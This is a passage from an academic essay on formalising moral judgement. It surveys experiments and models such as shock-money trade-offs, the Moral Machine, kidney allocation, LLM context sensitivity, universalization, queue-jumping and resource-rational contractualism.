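The formula correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in one experiment and 85 per cent in the other. That is impressive for so short a formula, but Crockett and colleagues estimated each person's parameters from her own choices. The figures therefore measure how well a few numbers summarise what she did, which is easier than predicting what she will do next. Many of the choices in such experiments are also easy to predict. Almost any sensible formula will predict that people refuse 10p for ten shocks and accept £10 for one.

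### What changes the weights

Crockett and colleagues estimated one κ for shocks to the decider and another for shocks to the stranger. Volunteers given a placebo would give up about 10p more to prevent a shock to the stranger than one to themselves, though most people would expect the opposite. Yu and colleagues report that an independent group found the same effect with a different experiment.

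Since κ is only an exchange rate, we can't use it to determine whether the stranger's pain counts for more or the money counts for less. Brain scans in another of Crockett's experiments favour the second explanation. In people who were especially reluctant to shock the stranger, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money earned from the stranger's pain than to money earned from their own. The researchers found no similar link between this reluctance and the brain's responses to pain. If this is right, the value of a pound depends on how one earned it. This is an interaction, which is hidden in the formula by the use of two values of κ.

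The same two features affect blame. When participants judged other people's decisions, they blamed a decider more if she caused more shocks and less if she earned more money from them, so profit apparently works as a partial excuse.

Drugs can also change the weights. Crockett and colleagues gave some volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity in the brain. The price of a shock to the stranger was 73p on citalopram and 44p on placebo, and the price of a shock to oneself was 60p on citalopram and 35p on placebo. Over the whole experiment, volunteers who took citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger. In the other experiment, some volunteers took levodopa, which raises dopamine. It had no significant effect on either κ taken separately, but it reduced the gap between them, and people who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. Neither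 drug changed the current needed to cause pain or the estimates of λ.

Other people's choices can have a similar effect. Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021), in *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, had 68 people in Oxford make 48 decisions, predict 50 decisions by a peer, with feedback, and then repeat their own decisions. The formula generated the peer's choices, with κ set at either 0.8 (the kinder peer) or 0.2 (the harsher one). Average κ rose from 0.44 to 0.52 among people who had studied the kinder peer, and fell from 0.50 to 0.41 among those who had studied the harsher one. This means the first group now wanted 38 per cent more money per shock and the second 31 per cent less. Beyond any general lean towards one kind of option, people gave more weight to whatever their peer seemed to care about, pain or profit, so simple imitation doesn't fully explain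 the change.

κ may change over time even without the influence of drugs or peers. Du, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment*, gave 58 people in China the same task before and after an eight-week period. The 26 who just waited became less concerned about sparing the stranger, mainly because they gave more weight to money. The 32 who took a mindfulness course showed no such decline. The groups were small, and people may have treated the task more like a game the second time.

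The formula in the Oxford experiment predicted 89 per cent of choices before people studied a peer and 90 per cent afterwards, even though the weights had changed in between. A good fit on one occasion therefore doesn't mean that the weights will be the same on another. Making κ depend on the drug, the peer and the date would predict behaviour better, but the result would be a strange formula for morality, since hardly anyone thinks that a drug Anna has been given changes whether she may shock a stranger.

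### One person or several

The shock experiments have only one victim at a time, so they can't show how people weigh one person's pain against the pain of several. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*. They asked 68 volunteers in South Korea to decide who should take a cold-pressor test, in which people keep a hand in painfully cold water. Either one person would take it for a longer time, or three or four people would each take it for a shorter time. One choice might be between 120 seconds for one person and 60 seconds each for three. (Nobody had to take the test as a result, but the volunteers mostly believed that somebody would.)

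A utilitarian would choose the single person in this example, because 120 seconds of pain is less than 180. The philosopher John Rawls held that social arrangements should be as good as possible for whoever is worst off. His principle favours the group here, since nobody would then suffer for more than 60 seconds. The volunteers chose the group 59 per cent of the time, which added an average of 68 seconds to the total pain.

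Zoh and colleagues also varied the default. Someone who thinks it is wrong to choose anybody's suffering, a view the researchers call Kantian, should leave the default alone. The volunteers chose the group more often when it was the default, but they showed no general preference for inaction.

Let *c* be the single person's time in the water, *g* the time for each member of the group, and *N* the number in the group. In the formula that did best, the value of choosing the single person over the group is

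V = (1 − α)(*Ng* − *c*) − α(*c* − *g* + φ)

The first bracket is the total pain this choice saves. The second is the extra burden on the single person, adjusted by φ. With α = 0 only the total matters, and with α = 1 only the burden on the worst-off person matters. If φ is negative, one person can bear somewhat more than the others before the extra burden counts against choosing her.

For the volunteers as a whole, α was 0.95 and φ was about −10. In the choice between 120 seconds for one person and 60 seconds each for three people, V is 0.05 × 60 − 0.95 × 50 = −44.5, so the group of three should suffer. If the single person's time is only 70 seconds, V is 0.05 × 110 − 0.95 × 0 = 5.5, so the single person should suffer. Values of φ varied widely. Someone with the same α but φ = 20 would still choose the group in the 70-second case, because V would be 5.5 − 28.5 = −23.

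Zoh and colleagues estimated how well each formula would predict choices it had not been fitted to. Fixing α at 1 made the predictions much worse, so people gave some weight to the total even though the fitted α was close to 1. Fixing α at 0 made the predictions worse still. Leaving out φ reduced accuracy by less, but the reduction was still about six times its standard error. The formula predicted choices better when the acceptable extra burden was a fixed amount than when it was a ratio, such as twice what the others bear.

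This is good evidence that the formula needs another term, but weaker evidence about what φ means. Zoh and colleagues interpret φ as a person's threshold for how much extra harm one individual could reasonably be asked to accept. But when the formula is multiplied out, φ appears only in −αφ, which is the same number in every decision. A volunteer who tended to pick the single person for any reason would have the same φ as one with a considered view about fair burdens. The brain scans offer some support for the threshold interpretation. People with similar values of φ also had similar responses to the worst-off person's pain in two brain regions, one of which earlier work had linked to balancing equality against the total. Asking the volunteers separately what burdens they think are acceptable, as Krupka and Weber did with social norms, would be more convincing.

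### Twenty kinds of character

Experimenters can guess the formula in advance when there are only two or three features, but this is much harder when there are dozens. On the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car should kill if it had to kill one. The groups could include twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, and pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. People in more than 200 countries made about forty million decisions.

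*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyses the roughly fifteen million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Its simplest model gives each kind of character a utility and adds up the utilities on each side. If the total for the left side exceeds the total for the right by *d*, the probability of saving the left side is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A computer then finds the utilities that make the actual decisions most probable.

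Some made-up figures show how this works. Suppose 73 per cent of people would save a girl rather than a man. The model fits this if her utility is 1 higher than his. If 73 per cent would also save a man rather than a dog, his utility should be 1 higher than the dog's. The girl's utility is then 2 higher than the dog's, so the model predicts that 88 per cent would save her rather than the dog. If the true figure is 97 per cent, no utilities fit all three comparisons exactly, and the computer calculates a compromise.

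Agrawal and colleagues fitted several models to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A utility for each kind of character | 71.9% |
| Both of these together | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Both together, with added interactions | 76.8% |

No model could predict close to 100 per cent of the choices, because people disagreed about the same dilemmas. If 70 per cent of visitors swerve in a dilemma, a model that predicts the same choice for everyone can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. Agrawal and colleagues put the overall limit at about 80 per cent.

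The neural network is a program that starts with no theory about which features matter or how they combine. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples. This network had more than 3,000 parameters, while the model with utilities and penalties had only 22. The simpler model did better when there was little data, but the network overtook it as the data increased. So the simpler model had to be missing some pattern in people's choices.

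To find what the simple model was missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas in which its predictions differed most from the network's. They did not use the dilemmas in which the simple model was furthest from the data because, with this many dilemmas, the largest errors are often flukes. In one case, 99 per cent of 649 people supposedly chose to kill four human beings to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. The network, which had been trained on all of these cases, predicted 17 per cent for the first.

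Many of these dilemmas involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. The simple model subtracted one penalty because the person was breaking the law and another because the car would have to swerve to save her. Together, these penalties outweighed the difference between the model's weights for a human and an animal. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70 per cent of people would choose to kill the person. The network predicted 27 per cent, and the actual figure was 30 per cent.

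The researchers added a rule that people come before animals, whatever the penalties. This rule gave wrong predictions about criminals, so they added an exception. In a follow-up experiment, new participants were between 11 and 28 percentage points less likely to save a criminal over a dog than to save any other human character over one. Children were another exception, as people penalised a group less for crossing illegally if it consisted only of children than if an adult was with them. This effect was less certain, because it was statistically significant in only three of the four comparisons in which the researchers expected it.

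A rule about promises similarly acquires exceptions for threats, and then exceptions to those exceptions. After four rounds, the readable model predicted as well as the network. The interactions raised its overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but they reversed its prediction in some dilemmas. An additive model can therefore be fairly accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a whole class of cases.

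### Thresholds and second thoughts

A model can fit people's choices without combining features the way people do. To study this, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public how they would decide who gets a donated kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). The participants said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between patients presented in pairs and explained their choices.

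A model with simple weights would multiply the number of children and other dependents by a fixed amount, so three would count three times as much as one. Some participants cared only about whether a patient had any dependents, and others only about young children. Some thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when patients on dialysis are in greater danger. To them, the difference between four and six years matters but the difference between one and four doesn't. No fixed weight per year can produce that pattern, because three years would always count more than two. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules.

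Formal models in general can represent thresholds. Instead of the number of dependents, we can use a feature that is 1 if the patient has any dependents and 0 otherwise. Some participants wanted to use certain features only to break ties, and we can write that rule down as easily as the priority for relieving suffering.

A more awkward habit was to ignore small differences between patients. Suppose someone ignores any difference of less than three years in how much life a transplant would add, and then prefers whoever has waited longer:

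| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the gains are close and the patient she prefers has waited longer. But she prefers A to C, because a four-year difference in gains is too large to ignore. Her choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them, although her rule can be stated in one sentence. Keswani and colleagues do not report any such cycles, and three comparisons per person would have been too few to show one.

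The participants also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it made the new kidney more likely to fail, and others because they blamed the patient for his illness. A single negative weight on drinking could fit both groups' choices, but it would make the wrong prediction for one group if the patient had fully recovered from his addiction.

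Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Keswani and colleagues took two of their comparisons from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024), a study in which many people gave different answers to the same dilemma at different times. Answers were least stable for the dilemmas that people found hardest.

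A model that returns probabilities can fit a person who answers the same question differently on two occasions, which a function that returns one verdict for each situation cannot. It also predicts that answers will change more often in hard cases. If a choice is so hard that someone has a 50 per cent chance of choosing patient A, her answers on two occasions will differ half of the time. In an easier case, where the chance is 95 per cent, they will differ less than 10 per cent of the time. Instability in hard cases is therefore weak evidence against fitted weights.

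The people who changed their minds while explaining themselves are a bigger problem. Someone who starts by giving weight to a patient's criminal record, and then decides that this is unfair, hasn't made a random error, and she would probably say that her earlier answers were mistaken. A model fitted to all her answers would average her old opinion with her new one and represent neither.

### Two theories that agree

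Averaging can cause problems even when people's moral views stay the same. Suppose a robot has to act on behalf of people who accept different moral theories. A standard proposal is for the robot to score each possible action under each theory, weight the scores by how much support the theory has, and choose the action with the highest weighted average. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should also depend on context. For example, a robot that has no time to work out an action's consequences should give less weight to a theory that relies on calculating them.

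In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin, which many patients may need, or one unconscious person. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, has a weight of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule where there is one and otherwise calculates the consequences, has a weight of 0.4. Both theories score the insulin higher. The weighted total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the insulin and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the person.

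The robot is bad at calculating consequences, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever its score depends on such a calculation. This applies to three of the four scores. The exception is two-level utilitarianism's score for saving the person, which comes from a rule about saving lives. The two weights for each action must still add up to 1, so they become:

| | Weight for the insulin | Score | Weight for the person | Score |
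|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot now saves the person, although both theories score saving the insulin higher. This could not happen if each theory had the same weight for both actions, because the action that scored higher under both theories would then have the higher average. Szabo and Modgil prove that such a reversal is possible for a broad class of rules that let context change the weights separately for each action.

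They think the reversal is acceptable and compare it to a puzzle about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments, largely because more of them had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual lesson from Berkeley, though, is that the departmental figures are more informative than the overall figure. By analogy, the robot should trust the two theories, which agree, more than the average.

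The calculation also treats unreliability oddly. Both scores for the insulin depend on poor calculations, so both weights shrink by the same factor, and rescaling them to add up to 1 restores their original values. The insulin's average is still 2.2, as if the robot had calculated perfectly. Szabo and Modgil's example is a good warning about letting context adjust weights, but it gives little reason to think the robot should save the person.

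### Programs without stated principles

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, can respond to a situation described in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose a list of features for them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether context affects the answers of 22 language models. In one of their dilemmas, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways, by spelling out the good consequences of breaking a moral rule, by describing the victims' suffering vividly, or by making the victims close to the person deciding, such as her family.

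Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strictly a model had kept to the rule in the original version.

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. The participants' answers shifted in the same direction, by 12 points when the victims were close to the decider, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the consequences were explicit. Most of the language models responded most strongly to explicit consequences. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its answers would shift in the same cases as theirs. One small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas but followed their response to vivid suffering fairly closely.

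This resembles the case of the learner who continued the series correctly up to 1000 and then wrote 1004. Answers to a set of simple dilemmas are consistent with many different ways of answering further ones, so two programs that give the same answers to the whole set may give different answers when a hostage is the decider's sister.

Such a program may still count as a formalisation. Its code and numbers are a finite text, it gives a probability for each answer, and a person or a machine can apply it to a new case. It also differs from a table of situations and verdicts. Agrawal and colleagues' network had about 3,000 numbers for fifteen million decisions, so it could not store them all, and its predictions about new decisions could turn out to be wrong.

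A generalist might therefore say that the whole program is a principle, namely that an act is permissible if and only if the program classifies it as permissible. This principle is finite and describes the program without exception, but it has many exceptions as a description of people's judgements. To accept it as a claim about what is permissible, we would need some reason to trust the program in cases where people disagree with it or have no opinion. It also doesn't explain why Anna may keep her money. She could ask the program for a reason, but its reply would be another output, and she would have to check whether it described what had produced the verdict.

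Sauter and Schirmer found a way to control how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responds to context. They compared the model's internal activity on original dilemmas with its activity on rewritten versions. Adding a multiple of the average difference strengthened the response to context, and subtracting it weakened or even reversed the response. The multiple works rather like κ, as a single number that controls how much something counts. Nothing in the program determines the correct setting. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need a low setting and a personal assistant a higher one.

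A particularist, who denies that morality has a finite statement, can accept all this, because a program could match people's judgements in every case tested even if she is right. A generalist can point to the Moral Machine, where researchers started with a network that nobody could read and ended with a list of weights and rules that predicted equally well. But that network had 42 known inputs. A language model can take anything expressed in words as input, so readable rules behind its verdicts would be much harder to find, if there are any.

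## Models of the reasoning behind moral judgements

Fitted weights show which facts affect a verdict and by how much. Some psychologists have instead tried to describe the steps people take to get from the facts to the verdict. If they succeed, one short procedure could give different verdicts in different contexts without a separate exception for each context.

### Rules like those of grammar

Theorists usually compare moral judgement with language. If "Anna paid Ben" is a sentence, and putting "Carol thinks that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence, these two rules generate infinitely many sentences, including "Carol thinks that Carol thinks that Anna paid Ben". English speakers recognise sentences they have never heard before, although few could state the rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested that our sense of justice might work similarly. The legal scholar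 John Mikhail turned this suggestion into a detailed theory in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

Much of Mikhail's evidence comes from cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, though each act kills one person and saves five. Mikhail thinks people first work out the structure of the act unconsciously. They put the events in order, identify what causes what, and separate the good effects from the bad ones. They then assume that the agent is aiming at the good effects, and work out which of the bad ones are means to that end. Finally, they apply rules that forbid harming someone as a means but may allow the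 same harm as a side effect of a greater good. These rules forbid pushing the man, because hitting him is what stops the trolley, but permit diverting it, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

Experiments that Levine, Chater and colleagues list in *Resource-rational contractualism* found that people distinguish means from side effects. But people's judgements also depend on whether the harm involves bodily contact and how the victim is related to the agent, so Mikhail's procedure would need more rules or inputs.

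Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007) that concepts from grammar are of limited value for studying moral judgement. Others, such as Kim Sterelny, reject Mikhail's view that some of the rules are innate, and point out that adults help children a great deal in learning morality. A formal model doesn't need innate rules, since learned rules can also be finite. A bigger problem for the comparison with grammar is that people give reasons for their moral verdicts and sometimes change their minds as a result, as four of the 20 people interviewed about kidneys did. People rarely change their minds this way about whether a string of words is a sentence.

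### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Mikhail's rules are about the harm an act does, so they don't explain why it seems wrong to pick a few flowers in a public park, which harms nobody. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people judge such acts by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This would explain why people don't think it's wrong to become a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone became one, but everyone already feels free to, and most people don't want to.

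In their main example, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new kind of hook would let each of them catch many more fish. A few of these hooks would do no harm, but if too many people used them, the fish would die out. John wants to use the new hook and knows that nobody else is going to. The question is whether he should.

Let *n* be the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and let U(*n*) measure how well things would go for the whole group if *n* people used it. The probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is

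P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(τ[U(0) − U(*n*)] + β))

The parameter τ sets how strongly the judgement depends on the difference between two imagined worlds, one in which nobody uses the hook and one in which everybody who wants to use it does. The parameter β sets which judgement the person tends towards when the two worlds are equally good.

Suppose that the lake can support four hooks and that seven would kill all the fish. Let U be 0 for up to four hooks, fall evenly to −1 at seven, and stay at −1 beyond that. With the made-up values τ = 3 and β = −1, we can compare the formula with two alternatives. The first is based only on what John's own hook will change. The second pessimistically assumes that everyone who wants the hook will use it, and calculates what one more would change.

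| People who want the hook | If everyone felt free | John's hook alone | One more hook after all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 19 | 12% | 73% | 73% |

The pessimist's figure rises again in the last row because 19 hooks would already have killed the fish. If eight people want the hook, Levine and colleagues' formula gives 12 per cent for this lake, but 73 per cent for a lake that can support ten hooks. The formula and its parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the context.

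Levine and colleagues tested these predictions on American volunteers recruited online. About 600 people read one of two stories. In one, none of the 19 other holidaymakers wanted the new hook, while in the other, all of them wanted it but had decided against it because they were worried about the fish. In both stories, John's using the hook would do no harm and break no rule. But 76 per cent of those who read the first story found it acceptable for him to use it, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the second.

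Levine and colleagues tested whether the people who read the second story had simply inferred that the holidaymakers had a norm against the hook. They told another 250 people that all the other holidaymakers would refuse the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. Fifty-one per cent accepted John's using one when too many hooks would kill the fish, compared with 93 per cent when the lake could support any number. The other holidaymakers refused in both stories, so a norm inferred from their refusal can't explain the difference.

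Another experiment bears on Kant's test of whether a maxim would destroy itself if everyone acted on it. In it, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. He doesn't need the fish, so he would still get what he wants if everyone used the oil. Yet acceptance fell from 71 per cent when nobody else wanted the oil to 42 per cent when the fishermen wanted it too. People seemed to care about what would happen to everybody, not just about whether John would defeat his own purpose.

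Levine and colleagues also tested how many people reason in this way by asking 350 people to judge John's act six times, with between 0 and 19 other people wanting the hook. Fifty-five per cent always found the act acceptable, 18 per cent never did, and only 27 per cent gave answers that varied with the number. Those who always accepted it may have considered only what John's own hook would do. Some of those who never did may have thought that even one hook would do harm, as about 15 per cent of a separate group of raters did.

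Levine and colleagues estimated τ and β only from the 27 per cent of people whose answers varied. This selection did not guarantee a good fit, since the answers could have varied in any way, but acceptance fell mostly at the threshold, and one pair of parameters fitted two lakes with different thresholds. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their idealised U with the raters' average opinions of how well things would go. The Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score is better, fell from 621 to 609. As both versions have two parameters, this means that the second made people's answers several hundred times more probable. But the researchers were comparing two versions of one model, on the same answers they had used to fit them.

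Even in a case chosen to bring out this kind of reasoning, most people's answers did not show it. Levine and colleagues don't claim that it is the only way people make moral judgements, or even the main one. They also studied 191 children aged 4 to 11, who heard about a boy taking a stone from a path for his collection. Most gave the same answer whether or not the other children wanted stones too. Of the 37 who changed their answer, 26 changed it in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one. A complete model would need a further rule for when people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, and nobody has supplied one. That rule might also differ between countries. *How universal is universalization*, a preprint on this question, notes that the earlier evidence came only from English-speaking residents of the United States.

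### Jumping the queue

The lake had no rule about hooks, so John's case called for a new one. The same question might also help people decide when to break an existing rule. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied the rule against jumping queues. They wrote 25 short stories set at a deli, outside a bathroom and at airport security, and analysed the answers of 301 people, each of whom read the stories for one setting. In one story, a customer eating soup drops his spoon and needs another. In others, someone at the back of the bathroom queue is about to be sick, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

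Participants said whether it was acceptable to jump the queue. They rated how much better or worse off this would make the queue-jumper, the people at the front, middle and back, and the queue as a whole. They also judged how likely the situation was, and how people would fare if everyone in that situation jumped the queue.

One simple rule is that people may go to the front if they don't want the main service, which at a deli is buying food. This rule would let a customer go first to ask a series of questions about next week's catering order, but not a diabetic who urgently needs to buy something sugary. Participants were more willing to let the diabetic go first. The share of people who gave permission also varied by degrees from story to story, which Awad and colleagues take as a hint that people don't follow a simple rule. This is weak evidence, because people who each followed a different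 simple rule could produce the same pattern.

Answers to the question about everyone in the same situation were the most closely related to whether people thought jumping the queue was permissible. Harm to the people waiting also mattered, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence. People judged the airport stories differently from the others.

Awad and colleagues represented these results with an extension of conditional preference networks, which are diagrams of how one preference depends on other things. For example, a man might never let anyone go ahead of him at the airport, but let people go ahead elsewhere unless he is late. The extended version has three layers: the facts of the story, a person's estimates of the consequences, and the verdict. The facts can also affect the verdict directly, which represents a quick judgement without estimating the consequences.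 They report that the model predicted people's verdicts better than most standard machine-learning methods.

This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people gave both the estimates and the verdicts. Someone who already thinks it is acceptable for the soup-eater to fetch a spoon might say for that reason that nobody would mind. The order in which people gave their estimates and verdicts had no detectable effect on the verdicts, but that doesn't tell us whether the estimates influenced the verdicts or the reverse.

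Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, avoided this problem by calculating the consequences. They built a virtual world in which characters queue for water, and simulated what would happen if every character headed straight for it. The simulation results, together with measures of harm and welfare, helped explain people's judgements of characters who left the queue.

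### What everyone would agree to

Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that much of morality is an attempt to find agreements that benefit everyone. The holidaymakers, for example, would probably agree to ban the hook if the fishing would be ruined when everyone used it. Ideally, all the people affected would negotiate. They seldom have the time, so they use shortcuts, which is why the theory is called resource-rational contractualism. Someone who wants a colleague's snack can imagine whether she would agree, or remember what she agreed to last time. People can also settle many cases at once by agreeing on a rule, or on how much each person's welfare should count. On this view, a weight like κ in the shock experiments could be part of an implicit bargain.

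Levine, Chater and colleagues illustrate what negotiators would agree to with a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first gains nothing, so the product is 0. Giving each person five tokens produces gains of $5 and $10, and the highest possible product, 50.

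People with better alternatives to a deal get more from it. If two people divide $10, and without a deal one would have $4 and the other nothing, the first gets *x* dollars, where *x* maximises (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*). This gives her $7 and the other person $3. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that many people object to some bargains of this kind, such as a terrible wage that a worker accepts because he has no better option.

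Experimenters have tested some parts of the theory. According to Levine, Chater and colleagues, pairs of people in laboratory experiments often divide money much as Nash's solution predicts, and consider the result fair. In their own experiment, participants judged whether someone could paint a neighbour's house blue to earn a large sum when the neighbour couldn't be reached. The judgements fitted the idea that this is permissible if the neighbour's share is large enough that she would have agreed. Models based on rules or on total welfare fitted less well. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since worked towards a probabilistic model of such imagined bargains in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*.

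The much broader claim, that many moral rules and much of our concern for welfare are shortcuts to a bargain, is still a proposal. Lieder, Cheung and Maier put forward a form of consequentialism as a rival view in *What is Morality for*, since moral rules might equally be shortcuts to the best consequences. Deciding between these views would require cases in which the two goals require different rules, just as they require different divisions of the tokens. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory can't easily explain many ordinary judgements, including those about animals and people not yet born, who can't bargain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which kind of moral thinking people use. Levine, Chater and colleagues have revised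 the theory in response to such criticisms in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

### Looking wide or looking far

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also start from the fact that nobody can think about everything, but they ask how much effort a moral problem requires. The breadth of someone's thinking, *b*, is the number of people or groups she distinguishes plus the number of connections between them. Its depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead she considers. In the simplest version of their model, total effort is proportional to *b* + *bH*. With 100 units of effort, she can look nine steps ahead if *b* is 10, three steps if *b* is 25, and only one step if *b* is 50.

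Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists, or the connector as well. Punishing all three quickly stops extreme views from spreading, but it causes resentment, which the connector slowly passes on to everyone. In the scores below, a number closer to zero means a better outcome.

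| Steps considered | Punish the extremists | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Two moderators with the same values would therefore disagree if one looked two steps ahead and the other looked ten. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some real moral disagreements arise this way. They also suggest that ethical theories are efficient ways of thinking under different limits, with utilitarians considering many people and contractualists considering a few in depth.

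These are proposals, and Kanwal and colleagues report no new data from people. The trade-off between breadth and depth follows from the costs they assume, and the reversal in the example depends on the numbers they chose for resentment and its spread. They also treat the value of each outcome as given and measure every theory's mistakes against total welfare over time. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the consequences would not accept that this rule is a shortcut to the highest total welfare.

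### Before the procedure starts

A particularist can accept all of these experimental results and still object that the procedures leave out the hardest part, which is choosing how to describe the act. Suppose Anna asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do what she is considering. If she describes it as breaking a promise, nobody could rely on promises any more, so she should pay Ben. If she describes it as breaking a promise made at knifepoint, very little would go wrong, and fewer people might use threats to extract promises. Anna can apply the formula to either description, but it doesn't determine which one she should use. She wanted to use it to find out whether the knife matters morally, but she has to know that already to choose a description.

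One act fits many rules, as with the learner's number series, and Levine and colleagues recognise this problem. When John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle could be that everyone may use it, that everyone named John may, or that everyone may on 17 July. Under the second principle, if only one man is called John, *n* is 1, and the probability in the earlier example rises from 12 to 73 per cent. Banning names and dates from principles wouldn't solve this, because John could say that every left-handed man with a red boat may use the hook.

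How serious the objection is depends on what the researchers gave each model as input:

| Model | Inputs that needed no moral judgement | Inputs that somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What if everyone felt free? | How many people want the hook, and how many hooks the lake can support | What counts as doing the same thing, and how bad losing the fish would be |
| Jumping the queue | The setting and the reason for jumping | What the main service is, what counts as the same situation, and how badly others would be affected |
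| Imagined bargaining | The money on offer | Who takes part, what they would accept, and whether they are free to refuse |
| *Bounded Morality* | None from real cases | Who matters, and how good each outcome is |

The objection only partly succeeds in the lake case. The number of people who want the hook and the number the lake can support are facts, and changing either one changed people's verdicts, so the model did more than return a moral judgement that somebody had put into it. But the experimenters had written the story so that "using the new hook" was the obvious description of the act.

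The queue model relied more on judgement. Awad and colleagues admit that people could disagree about whether the main service at the deli was buying food or getting anything from the cashier. Their best predictor also came from a question about everyone "in this situation", so participants had to decide whether that meant everyone who had dropped a spoon or everyone with a quick request. Kwon and colleagues' simulation calculated the consequences, but the researchers still had to define the act as heading straight for the water.

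Bargaining theories face the same difficulty with Anna's promise. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which recommends such a theory as a standard for AI systems, counts an agreement as a contract only if it is free from deception, manipulation and coercion. This correctly excludes a promise made at knifepoint, but someone would still have to decide whether merely threatening to stop speaking to her was coercion.

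Generalists could ask people how they would describe each act and use the answers as a further input. This might predict verdicts very well, but it would leave the choice of description to human judgement. They can also point out that grammar is considered formal even though it needs a dictionary to specify that "Ben" is a name and "paid" is a verb. But a dictionary is finite, and the moral equivalent would be a list of every feature that can belong in an act's description. McKeever and Ridge think such a list could be complete, while Holton thinks there would always be more to add. These experiments can't show who is right, because the researchers decided in advance which features their stories would contain.

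## What a model that fits shows about morality

Suppose researchers find a short equation that predicts nearly every choice people make about promises, money and harm, even when they test it on new people and new cases. It would be tempting to conclude that moral values can be formalised, but the full argument has several more steps:

1. The equation predicts people's choices.
2. The choices express people's moral judgements.
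3. Those judgements are mostly correct.
4. The features in the equation are what make acts right or wrong, and don't just accompany whatever does.
5. The equation also works in situations that nobody has described in terms of those features beforehand.
6. When the equation and people's choices disagree, the choices are mistaken.
7. So the equation states what is right.

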